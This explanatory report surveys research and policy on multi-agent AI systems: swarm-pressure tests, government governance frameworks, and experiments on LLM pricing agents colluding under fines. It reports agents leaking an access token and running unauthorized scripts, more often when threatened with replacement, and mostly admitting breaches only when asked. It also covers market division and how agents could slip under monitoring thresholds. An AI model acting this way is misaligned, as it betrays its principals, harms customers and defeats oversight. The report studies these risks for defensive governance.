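The American company AE Studio tested what happens when faulty agents far outnumber the one sound agent. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that a coding agent had to repair a pricing service while keeping an access token secret. The 24 other agents on a forum had the solution, but they demanded the token and required the coding agent to run an unfamiliar script before they would help.

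In 181 trials, agents gave away the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time, compared with 2% and 0% on an ordinary help forum. Without signatures, a group of 25 can tolerate at most eight faulty members, and tolerating 24 would take at least 73 participants. Signatures let honest members agree with one another despite any number of traitors, but they would not have helped this agent because it had no honest peer to agree with.

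The agent's principal had already told it to keep the token secret, so a voting protocol would have been the wrong tool even in a friendlier forum. The question was whether the agent would follow that instruction or the crowd. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, recommends storing secrets where the agent can't reach them. For example, software outside the agent could attach the token to approved requests without showing it to the model.

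It is less clear whether the number of hostile peers mattered. The forum combined many peers with an attractive offer, and TechRadar does not report whether the ordinary forum also asked for the token. A single helpful stranger making the same offer might have been just as effective. The researchers could test this by repeating the trials with one, five and 24 peers making identical demands. The agents' own instructions also added pressure. When the researchers told agents they would be replaced if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat.

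Another part of the test gives some idea of how often an agent would get into this situation by itself. According to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, a summary on a news aggregator, the researchers ran 49 trials without explicitly mentioning the forum. Agents opened it in 80% of trials and signed up in 59%, but only three posted the token and five ran the script.

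Most agents that broke the rules admitted it only when asked. Of the 43 that gave away the token, eight told their users without being asked, and all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when asked. These counts are too high to come from the 181 trials alone, so they presumably include other runs. Asking every agent at the end of its task would have exposed most of the breaches, but only after the damage was done. It would be unwise to rely on the same candour from an agent with more to hide.

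### Whether mixing models helps

AE Studio tested nine models, and they behaved very differently. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the swarm in 50 trials, while the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material. The members of a group that included all three would not all have failed together. This is the argument for building a group from several model families, so that a flaw in one family affects only some of the members.

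The arithmetic is less favourable than it sounds. Suppose that each family has a 10% chance of failing, that all its members fail together, and that different families fail independently of one another. A group of ten then has the following chances of exceeding three faults:

| Composition of the group | Chance of more than three faults |
|---|---|
| One model | 10% |
| Two families, five agents each | 19% |
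| Four families, with three, three, two and two agents | 5% |
| Ten unrelated models | 1.3% |

Two families are worse than one by this measure, because the failure of either exceeds the limit. But if all ten agents share one model and it makes a mistake, they all vote for the wrong answer and the group adopts it. If one of two families makes the mistake, its five votes fall short of the seven needed, so the group stalls and someone can investigate. Both families would make mistakes at once only 1% of the time. Mixing two families therefore mostly replaces wrong decisions with stalls, which is usually better when a person is available to resolve them. It offers less protection against malicious agents, which could cast conflicting votes. To improve liveness as well, a group needs at least four families, none with more members than the number of faulty agents the group can tolerate.

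All this assumes that families fail independently, but there is little direct evidence of how far they do. In one example from Jo's paper, eight honest evaluators from four families (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen) scored ten answers to the same question. The system picked a correct answer, with a combined score of 88.2, but a wrong answer came fourth with 83.0, ahead of two correct ones. Five of the eight evaluators, including at least one from each family, preferred this wrong answer to the correct one ranked just below it. One of the Claude models scored the wrong answer slightly above the winner. On this one question, mixing families did not prevent the evaluators from sharing an error.

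Models from different companies can share undesirable behaviours as well as errors. In the experiments on peer-preservation, all eight models protected their peers in at least some trials. Companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so some overlap is unsurprising.

Giving the agents in a group different information may work better than giving them different models, and a group can do both. The Decoder article *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how Cursor, a maker of coding software, tested several ways of reviewing an agent's work. One reviewer saw the full record of what the agent had done, another saw only the result, and a third saw only the codebase. None caught everything, but together they were more reliable. This is Cursor's own account, without published error rates.

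A developer can test whether two models provide independent checks by giving both the same questions with known answers. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1% of the questions. If both are wrong on 6%, the second model catches only four in ten of the first one's errors. The test questions should resemble the tasks the group will perform, since two models may make different mistakes in arithmetic but the same ones when reading contracts.

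## Protocol safeguards and governance mechanisms in two government frameworks

A voting protocol can bring a group of agents to one answer even when some of them send false information, but people have to decide which agents get a vote and what happens to an agent caught sending false information. When the agents belong to several companies, the companies have to make these decisions together. Australia and Singapore both published guidance on this in 2026, and each combines technical rules with institutional arrangements.

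### Checking an action and judging it

A protocol safeguard checks whether an action is valid. Authentication establishes who sent a message, and permissions determine whether the sender may do what it asks. A message format rejects requests with missing or unexpected fields, a rate limit restricts how often an agent can make requests, and a voting rule blocks a proposal until enough members approve it. None of these checks depends on why an agent is acting. If an agent may spend up to £1,000, a £900 payment goes through whether it is for paper or a bribe. But the checks are fast and consistent, and an agent can't get past them by being persuasive.

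A governance mechanism determines who sets the £1,000 limit, who investigates when money goes missing, what the agent's owner must then do, and who hears the owner's appeal. The people involved can consider purpose and context, but they are slower than software and may be biased or mistaken.

*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, includes an example that combines a governance mechanism with a protocol safeguard. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month the human resources director issues a signed credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The director's decision is the governance mechanism,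 and the hardware's check is the protocol safeguard. If the director sets the cap too high, the hardware will still allow transfers up to that amount.

An automatic sanction is harder to classify. Suppose software suspends any agent that makes three invalid payments. Like a protocol safeguard, it applies the rule without judging the agent's purpose, but it also imposes a penalty that the agent's owner may not deserve. The suspension is best understood as a governance decision that people made in advance and software carries out, so someone should be able to review it afterwards. Rejecting one invalid payment needs less review, because the owner can usually correct the payment and send it again.

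### Two documents that bind nobody

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned and published the Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. The document states that it doesn't commit the government to any course of action, and Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They give companies a way to choose controls and show policymakers which risks no existing organisation is in a position to deal with.

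Singapore's framework gives more direct instructions. IMDA launched it in January 2026. Version 1.5, issued in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, added a section on multi-agent risks. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Companies could also make parts of either document binding on one another by contract.

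The two documents agree on many of the risks, but their agreement is not independent, because IMDA cites an earlier Gradient Institute report as a source for its list of multi-agent risks. IMDA also acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far these risks differ from those of single agents.

### Architecture or control

IMDA classifies groups of agents by how they divide their work. In a sequential system, each agent passes its output to the next. In a supervisor system, one agent calls on specialists. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. A developer chooses these patterns, so IMDA's "swarm" would not cover the self-organised agents that attacked Hugging Face.

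Reid and colleagues classify groups of agents by who controls them. Under "singular governance", one organisation runs all the agents. Under "federated governance", several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In an "open environment", no central authority governs the agents, and an agent may have little information about the others it meets.

Classifying a system by its architecture shows where an error will spread, since a mistake early in a sequence reaches every later agent. It doesn't show who can stop the error, because that also depends on who owns the agents. A supervisor with four specialists has the same architecture whether one company owns all five agents or five companies own one each, but only a single owner could inspect them all and switch them off.

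The Australian report starts from the problem that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise between them that no single organisation's controls cover. A company can read its own agent's messages, change its instructions or shut it down, but it can't do any of this to a supplier's agent. The Australian government's summary of the report compares the solution to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within a shared framework.

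Open environments have no such framework to join. Reid and colleagues describe two responses. A company can restrict its agent to a few tools and narrow goals, which is safer but makes the agent less useful. Or it can let the agent deal only with others that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards, an approach they call "polycentric governance". That would require identity registers, reputation systems and lists of trusted tools, and few of these exist yet.

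The attack on Hugging Face complicates this scheme. OpenAI had the authority to stop every agent on the message board, but such authority is of little use if nobody exercises it. The agents also harmed Hugging Face, which had no control over them. A company that plans for singular governance should therefore also consider what its agents could do if they escaped.

### What each document recommends

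| Problem | Controls in the Australian report | Controls in Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors | Structured messages, a mix of models, an agent that keeps the others on task, saved states to return to | Structured messages, limits on shared memory, tracing of untrusted data, review of changes to any agent |
| Collusion | Structured messages, monitoring of messages, reasoning and actions across all agents, tests in which agents believe nobody is watching, automatic pauses | Tests of how agents behave together |
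| Collective agency and other emergent behaviour | Monitoring of the whole population of agents | Tests of the whole system, gradual release, continuous monitoring with some human review |

Reid and colleagues illustrate cascading errors with an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and become corrupted, and they abandoned their work to recover it, although people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

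A structured format could have helped here by rejecting a contact list with no contacts. But the file would have passed the same check if the second agent had made up 93 names. Returning to a saved state from before the file appeared would have worked in both cases, if somebody had recognised the error. The people in this experiment did recognise it, but they had no way to make the agents accept the correction.

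IMDA's example of collusion is tacit price-matching between agents at different organisations. But most of its advice is for a single organisation, which can't easily include its rivals' agents in a test. The Australian proposal is better suited to this kind of collusion, because a shared framework could require every participant to hand over monitoring data.

Some of the proposed monitoring has known weaknesses. Reid and colleagues suggest reading agents' written reasoning, but IMDA warns that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent does. In pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, altering an agent's reasoning altered its prices, which suggests that the reasoning is still worth reading. Tests in which agents are told they are not being monitored work only if the agents believe it, and one of DeepMind's mathematics agents guessed that it might be in a test.

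Neither document has a specific remedy for collective agency, where a group could act as an agent with goals or abilities its members lack. Reid and colleagues warn that groups could acquire capabilities that no principal approved, but population-level monitoring would only detect this, not prevent it. IMDA points out that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents. If ten agents each have three options, testing each agent separately covers 30 cases, but their options combine in 59,049 ways. Developers can test only a sample of these combinations, which supports IMDA's advice to release agents gradually and keep monitoring them.

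### Five buyers in one marketplace

Suppose five restaurant chains each have an agent that buys tomatoes from growers through the same online marketplace. The chains compete for the tomatoes and usually pay about £2 a kilo.

The marketplace receives a **forged message** that appears to come from the first chain's agent and cancels an order for two tonnes of tomatoes. The marketplace requires signatures, and the forger doesn't have the chain's key, so the software rejects the message. This protocol safeguard is enough to protect the order, though somebody may want to find out who sent the forgery. If the forger had stolen the key, the signature would have been valid and the cancellation would have gone through. Someone would then have to decide who pays for tomatoes that had already left the farm. The marketplace's agreement could make each chain responsible for every message signed with its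 key until it reports the key stolen.

Later, the second chain's agent starts sending fifty requests a second. A rate limit of one request a second protects the marketplace immediately, whether the cause is an attack or a bug. The limit has to apply to the whole chain, because with a per-agent limit the chain could register fifty agents and send just as many requests. This is one reason Reid and colleagues recommend tying every agent's identity to its principal, although identity checks also have limitations. Governance is still needed to set the limit and decide whether a chain with a thousand restaurants should get a larger allowance than one with ten.

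The next week, all five agents cut their offers to £1.60 within an hour, an example of **parallel prices**. Every offer has a valid signature and the right format and respects the rate limit, so it passes these protocol safeguards. As with the kettle sellers, the cause could be collusion or something innocent, such as a warm spell that has produced too many tomatoes, and the pattern alone can't show which. To find out, an investigator needs records from all five chains and prices from other markets. Only governance can give the investigator the authority to demand the chains' records.

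Reid and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, which automatically interrupt trading when a suspicious pattern appears. These act quickly but can't identify what caused the pattern. If a surplus makes all five offers fall together twelve times a year, and collusion does so once, twelve of the thirteen alarms will be false. An automatic response should therefore be mild and easy to reverse, such as a one-hour pause, and fines should wait for an investigation.

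In this case the marketplace goes further and suspends all five agents. The fourth chain disputes its suspension, saying that its agent merely responded to the surplus. Software can enforce the suspension, preserve the records and lift the suspension after a fixed time, but it can't determine whether the chain deserved it. A panel could check whether the agent would have offered £1.60 without seeing its rivals' bids. The chain still needs tomatoes in the meantime, so the panel might let its agent trade if an employee approves each order.

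Reid and colleagues include dispute resolution among the terms that participants should agree on before their agents enter a shared environment. IMDA recommends giving users a person to contact if they are unhappy with an agent's decision. That helps a customer complain to the company that runs the agent, but it doesn't give one company an independent hearing in a dispute with another.

### Responsibility across organisations

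IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Other companies may also have contributed, including the model developer, the platform provider, and the suppliers of the agent's software and tools. IMDA advises deployers to settle in contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to ask suppliers for logs and for credentials specific to each agent. If a supplier won't provide these, the deployer should reduce what the agent can do or look for an alternative.

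IMDA recommends that companies link each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and record on whose behalf the agent acts. An agent should never have more authority than the person who authorised it, and it should not be able to pass that authority on. These rules let a company trace an action back to a person. If an agent is linked to a supervising agent, this works only if the supervisor is itself linked to a person.

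By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD restricts agents built into another company's software to acting within that software, so they can't move freely through MSD's own data and systems. MSD reasons that suppliers test their agents on their own platforms but may not have tested what happens when an agent works across several.

Contracts bind only those who sign them, and the growers in the tomato market may have no contract with the restaurant chains' software suppliers. Even if those companies divided liability fairly among themselves, that alone wouldn't show the growers whom to pursue. The growers would also have to show which agent caused their loss. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article, argues that this is unusually difficult because agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and one "agent" may consist of several instances running on different models. Tacit collusion makes this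 harder, since no single agent's offers would have lowered the price on their own.

A company might also argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that responsibility ends up in the wrong place if developers can call a harm unforeseeable because the chain of events behind it was new or obscure. The article is about personal injury, and collusion falls under different law, but the reasoning applies fairly well to both. The restaurant chains could easily have known that agents told to maximise profit sometimes collude, because researchers had shown it repeatedly, even though the chains could not have predicted the exact sequence of bids that led to £1.60.

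Reid and colleagues consider only failures in which the people in charge keep to the agreed rules, but a shared agreement must also deal with companies that break it deliberately. For example, the owners of the five chains might privately agree to tell their agents to offer £1.60. Ordinary competition law already covers that, but the investigator would need access to the owners' communications as well as the agents'.

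### The case for governing the environment

Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that developers and governments should put as much effort into the conditions under which agents interact as into making each kind of agent safe. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back with nothing, while ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time.

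They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning each agent with human values. They expect such swarms because well-behaved agents may still produce bad results together, and because any real environment will contain some agents that behave badly or were built to cause harm. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies conflict and arms control, makes a point similar to the first, and recommends limits on interactions as well as on individual agents.

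Bariach and Law compare the situation to the "state of nature" that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described in 1651, in which people live in constant conflict because no common power restrains them. Hobbes proposed that people give up some of their freedom to a ruler who could enforce rules on everybody, rather than trying to make people better.

Enforcement could change what the captains do without changing what they value. Suppose the catch is worth £1,000 and the fine for ignoring a warning is £5,000. If the harbour authority catches one offender in ten, the expected fine is £500, and fishing still pays. If it catches one in four, the expected fine is £1,250, and a captain who cares only about money will turn back too. Then the captains who wanted to spare the whales no longer lose out to their rivals.

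DeepMind's mathematics contest closely resembles the fishing story, since honest agents lost problems to cheats and a few of them then began cheating too. But most of the agents that knew about the cheat refused to use it, which suggests that training individual agents still matters a great deal. Bariach and Law also consider such training essential.

The idea that groups of agents need designed institutions predates language models. *When “Agentic” Goes Rogue* (2026) points to decades of research on software agents, which found that useful systems relied on explicit roles, norms, protocols and incentives rather than leaving coordination to emerge by itself. But the agents in those systems were usually much less capable than current ones, and less able to look for ways round the rules.

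### Power, cost and speed

Hobbes's solution gives one party a lot of power. The operator of the tomato marketplace could write the rules, read every chain's bids, suspend agents and judge appeals against its own decisions. If it earned a commission on the value of each sale, it would make more money when tomatoes were expensive, so it might be too quick to treat low offers as collusion. An independent appeals panel, published rules and records that the operator can't alter would reduce this risk. Buyers and growers could also move to another marketplace, if there is one. Polycentric governance avoids a single ruler, but an agent may manipulate the reputation systems it depends on, for example by posing as several participants that vouch for one another.

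Shared controls also cost money, and the cost is proportionally highest for small companies. If meeting the marketplace's requirements costs £20,000 a year, that is 2% of spending for a chain that buys £1 million of tomatoes a year and 20% for one that buys £100,000. Strict rules might therefore drive out smaller buyers and leave a few large ones, which would find it easier to collude.

One way to limit the burden of controls is to match them to the risk. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining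 10%. This is the company's own account, from a setting with a single owner. In a marketplace, the participants would first have to agree on which actions are risky.

War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns that agents can adapt and coordinate at machine speed, while human institutions investigate afterwards. DeepMind's mathematics contest, for example, was over before any panel could have met. This is a good reason to use automatic pauses, but people can still govern agents by agreeing in advance what the software should do and reviewing the result later.

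Agents can also learn the rules and adapt to them, which is harder to prevent. Suppose the marketplace interrupts trading whenever all five offers fall by more than 5% in an hour. Six hourly cuts of 4% would bring the price from £2.00 to about £1.57 without triggering the rule, and agents could discover this by trial and error. A limit on the total fall over a week would catch the pattern, but it would also interrupt trading in a genuine surplus. IMDA recommends refusing by default any new kind of action that has no approval policy, but that wouldn't help because each cut looks like an ordinary bid.

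## A simulated market governed by rules, monitoring and sanctions

A marketplace can publish its rules in advance and use software to penalise violations. *Institutional AI* reports a large simulated test of this approach with language-model agents running competing firms. Some firms faced no rules, some received a written ban on collusion, and some faced a program that monitored the market and fined them. Collusion fell sharply only among the firms that could be fined. This is good evidence that penalties change how agents behave, but weaker evidence that customers benefited.

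### Competing in quantities

The firms played a Cournot game, in which each firm chooses how much to produce rather than what price to charge, and the market price falls as total output rises. Economists have used the model to study oil, coal and wholesale electricity.

Suppose two firms can both make red paint and blue paint. A tin of either costs £10 to make and sells for £100 minus the total number of tins of that colour. If one firm makes 30 tins of red, the other can make q tins, sell them for £(70 − q) each and earn £q(60 − q), which is highest when q is 30. Neither firm can then gain by changing its output alone, which makes this the competitive outcome of the game (the "Cournot–Nash equilibrium"). Both colours sell for £40 a tin, and each firm earns £900 on each colour, or £1,800 per round.

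The firms do better if one makes only red and the other only blue. A firm with a colour to itself earns £q(90 − q), which is highest at 45 tins and a price of £55. Each firm now earns £2,025, while customers pay £15 more per tin and buy a quarter less paint. This is market division, in which competitors share out products, customers or territories instead of competing for them.

Each firm is tempted to break the arrangement. If the red firm also makes an average of 22.5 tins of blue, blue paint sells for £32.50 and the red firm earns an extra £506.25. But if the blue firm responds by making red, both go back to earning £1,800, which is £225 less per round than under the division. After three such rounds, the red firm has lost more than it gained. A firm will therefore respect the division if it values a pound of profit next round at about 69p or more today.

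A regulator can remove the advantage of dividing the market by fining each firm more than £225 per round on average. If it detects the division in 30% of rounds, each fine has to exceed £750. The general condition in *Institutional AI*, which doesn't require the agents to care about the rules, is pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that the evidence leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion.

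### From high prices to divided markets

The experiment builds on earlier work with price-setting agents. In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, and ran this 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. With one set, the agents together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. Each agent also tended to lower its price after its rival did, and this effect faded over several periods, as one would expect if the agents were punishing price cuts.

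But Keystone, a consultancy, ran GPT-4o and o3-mini agents for longer and saw prices settle at the competitive level. The later result of Fish and colleagues with GPT-5.2, however, suggests that the problem persists in newer models.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by how agents would react if a rival undercut them. Two agents may charge a high price because each would punish the other for cutting its price, or because neither has thought of cutting its own. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to make one agent cut its price and watch what the other does.

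In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two agents set quantities, rather than prices, for two products over 50 rounds. The agents could not communicate and were not told when the game would end. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival's costs were reversed. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with one product to itself, and customers received about 73% of the benefit they would have had under competition. Agents running on several other models also divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm customers.

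Some specialisation would occur without collusion, because a firm should make more of what it makes cheaply. With these costs, competition would give the cheaper producer about 64% of each market. In another run, the costs differed by only $1, so competition would give the cheaper producer just 51 or 52%, but the agents still divided the market.

The instructions may have encouraged them by telling each agent that making very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified if this raised profit. Lin and colleagues think the agents stayed out of each other's markets for fear of retaliation, and one agent wrote that it should watch for "sudden retaliation". However, an agent had little to gain by entering a market that its rival was already flooding. If the rival made 80 units, entry would have brought in about $50 a round, compared with $200 if the rival had made only 60, the monopoly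 level.

### How the governance graph works

*Institutional AI* repeats this market with newer models and adds a "governance graph", a published diagram of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. It works as follows:

1. Before trading starts, the system publishes a file called the manifest, which contains the graph, the penalties and the rules for applying them. A firm starts as Active and can move to Warning, Fined and Suspended. A further state, Credited, is a short period of rehabilitation.
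2. Each round, a program called the Oracle checks the firms' past quantities and market shares for four patterns. Both firms may have changed output sharply in the same direction, their outputs may have stayed unusually similar, one firm may dominate a product, or a firm may concentrate on one product. If the figures cross a fixed threshold, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence.
3. The published rules determine which move the evidence calls for, such as from Active to Warning.
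4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the manifest permits this move and then carries it out. A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and rise with repeated breaches. A suspended firm can produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
5. The Controller records the case, the evidence and the result in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so a reader can check which rules applied.
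6. Each firm's agent receives a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on returning to good standing. Two clean rounds can earn a credit, which lowers the firm's fine by one level. Warnings and suspensions also expire.

Neither program uses a language model, so an agent can't persuade either one to drop a case. They also leave the firm free to choose its quantities, except during a suspension.

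Applied to the paint example, a 35% fine on £2,025 is about £709, slightly too low to deter division if the regulator detects it 30% of the time. A 75% fine is about £1,519 and more than enough. At 100%, a firm keeps nothing no matter what it produces, so its only reason to change is the prospect of regaining good standing.

The escalating penalties resemble the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting human institutions, and the system's rules use a format she helped devise. The system also lets penalised agents recover, which matters because a firm with no hope of recovery has little reason to stop colluding.

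### Results under three regimes

The researchers compared three regimes. "Ungoverned" agents received no rules. "Constitutional" agents received a written notice that prohibited them from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored. (This is unrelated to Anthropic's training method of a similar name.) "Institutional" agents were subject to the governance graph.

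The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three set-ups paired copies of the same model and three paired different models. Each set-up ran 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime.

The researchers measured collusion using market concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 if two firms split a product equally and 1 if one firm has it all. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. They compared both with the level expected under competition and combined them into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

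| Outcome | Ungoverned | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (higher of the two firms) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

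The governance graph lowered the average score in all six set-ups. Groups of different models colluded about as much as groups of identical ones, although Keppo and colleagues found that most differences between sellers weakened collusion on price. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a mixture of models will keep a market competitive.

The threat of a fine rarely deterred the agents by itself. The Controller imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. The agents seem to have learned more from being fined, or seeing rivals fined, than from reading the rules.

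The researchers had also tuned the penalties in the same kind of market, so the penalties might work less well in a different one. They fixed the rules before collecting the final runs, so they did not just pick the most flattering results.

### Whether a written ban binds

*Institutional AI* concludes that "declarative prohibitions do not bind under optimisation pressure". The averages support this for the ban it tested, and the mathematics agents that ignored an unenforced rule are another example. But the ban's effect varied between models. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Each average comes from only 15 runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

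The experiment didn't vary the optimisation pressure, since every agent had the same goal of maximising long-run profit. Researchers could test this part of the claim by weakening the instruction to maximise profit and seeing whether the ban became more effective.

The ban was also hard to follow. It prohibited agents from specialising in one product and leaving the other to their rival, but told them to choose the quantities that would maximise their firm's profit. An agent whose second product cost $10 more to make had a legitimate reason to specialise somewhat, and the ban did not specify how much specialisation was allowed.

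A simpler ban had a strong effect in a different market. Keppo and colleagues told price-setting agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Two patient agents that had charged 22% more than the competitive price then charged 29% less, leaving them almost no profit. A shop owner would probably not want an agent to give up that much profit to avoid suspicion.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with a penalty. He used the price-setting market and instructions of Fish and colleagues, with two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1. His collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. With the instructions that produced the higher prices, the index was 0.57 without regulation and 0.24 when the agents were warned that somebody was monitoring the market. A penalty that grew with accumulated overcharging reduced it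 to 0.08.

The penalty was hidden from the agents, who saw only lower profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they suspected a regulator. By contrast, the governance graph's notices combined the threat of fines with regular feedback and the advice to "diversify across commodities". That advice might have been enough without the fines, but Garra's result shows that a financial penalty can work without any advice. However, the result comes from only seven runs per condition, in a market where firms set prices.

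Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, found that the best form of oversight depends on the model. They compared logging an agent's prices, asking it to revise a price once, and vetoing a price. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while a request to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices past it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under all three.

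The evidence therefore shows that bans are unreliable, but not that they never work. A company could add one to its agent's instructions at almost no cost, but it would have to test the effect on each model it used, and again when that model changed.

### Division without harm, and harm without division

The researchers scored the governance graph partly on concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the Oracle checks for. The notices also advised agents to avoid both, so an agent could follow this advice and get a good score without competing any harder.

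In the paint example, the firms could each make 22.5 tins of each colour. Each colour would still sell for £55, and each firm would earn £2,025, the same as if they had divided the market. But the firms would have equal shares of both colours and would not specialise, so the researchers' scale would show no evidence of collusion.

The Oracle checks whether the firms' outputs stay unusually similar, but this wouldn't help here. Two competing firms with the same costs would each make 30 tins of each colour, so their outputs would be just as similar. Collusion reduces the total output of each colour from 60 tins to 45.

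The scale can also indicate collusion when customers are better off than under competition. According to *Institutional AI*, agents in an earlier version of Lin's experiment often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Given Lin's costs and demand, 85 units of each product would sell for $57.50, whereas competition would produce about 73 units at $63.33. The scale would still class this as severe collusion because the firms specialise more than three times as much as competitors would.

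Total profits fell by 16% under the governance graph, possibly because customers paid less, but the fines also reduced profits. Prices, or the consumer surplus that Lin and colleagues measured, would be a better test of whether the institution helped customers.

In practice, agents might find other strategies that the Oracle was not designed to detect. The experiment had only two firms, which couldn't exchange messages, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. They propose deliberately attacking the institution to find such loopholes. One way would be to reward some agents for raising the price without triggering a case, and observe which strategies they use.

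### False accusations and unknown costs

In the simulation, the researchers know every firm's costs and the demand for each product, so they can calculate what competition would look like. A real regulator usually can't. A price of £55 for a tin of red paint is the monopoly price if the tin costs £10 to make, but the competitive price if it costs £32.50. The firms know the true cost and have a reason to exaggerate it.

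Firms can divide a market completely without colluding. Suppose each firm can make its own colour for £10 a tin and its rival's for £60. Neither would enter the other's market, because even the monopoly price of £55 would not cover its costs. A regulator that looked only at market shares would fine both firms for staying out of markets where they would lose money. Garra's hidden penalty has a similar weakness, because the regulator has to know the competitive price to calculate the penalty.

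A regulator could ask for invoices, compare prices in similar markets or see how prices respond when a supplier's costs change. None of these is as precise as the calculation in the simulation, so some accusations will be false. The Oracle's designers tried to keep false alarms rare, but they had no independent way to identify the innocent firms, so we can't tell how many of the 427 fines were undeserved.

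False alarms also weaken deterrence. Suppose the regulator fines firms in 30% of the rounds in which they divide the paint market, but also in 10% of the rounds in which they compete. Dividing the market then raises the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine has to be £1,125 instead of £750 to cancel the extra £225. An honest firm would lose an average of £112.50 per round in fines. If the regulator were as likely to fine honest firms as dishonest ones, no fine would deter collusion.

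Firms can recover from a sanction under the governance graph, but they cannot contest it. A firm with an honest reason to specialise can regain good standing only by making more of a product that loses it money. Like the suspended tomato buyer, it needs a panel that can hear its evidence.

### An overseer that errs or takes sides

The rules and the market data are public, and the Oracle always applies the rules in the same way, so an outsider with its code could rerun it and compare the results with the log. This would expose a case the operator had invented or dropped, provided the recorded quantities were accurate. A panel that decided cases in private would be much harder to check.

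But the log can't show whether the rules are fair. One test for recovery in *Institutional AI* is that concentration is at most 0.65, which allows one of two firms a share of about 77%. If a firm with 75% of the red paint market persuaded the operator to choose that threshold, the log would show only that the operator had applied its published rule correctly.

The operator of the tomato marketplace would have a similar conflict of interest. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) gives some support for dividing an overseer's powers. It placed agents in government roles under three arrangements of authority and oversight, and its results suggest that misconduct may depend more on the institution's structure than on the model. This matters most if language models take over some of the judgements, since they would have more discretion than the Oracle.

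### Preventing a breach instead of punishing it

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) adapted the governance graph to a different problem, cheating in a barter market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. The researchers also added simple programs that always cheated, starting with four after 50 rounds and reaching 16 by the last 50 rounds.

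They compared eight arrangements by how much the honest agents gained over 200 rounds. These are some of the results:

| Arrangement | Gain for honest agents |
|---|---|
| A neutral mediator that carries out trades | 1,556 |
| Governance graph | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 685 |

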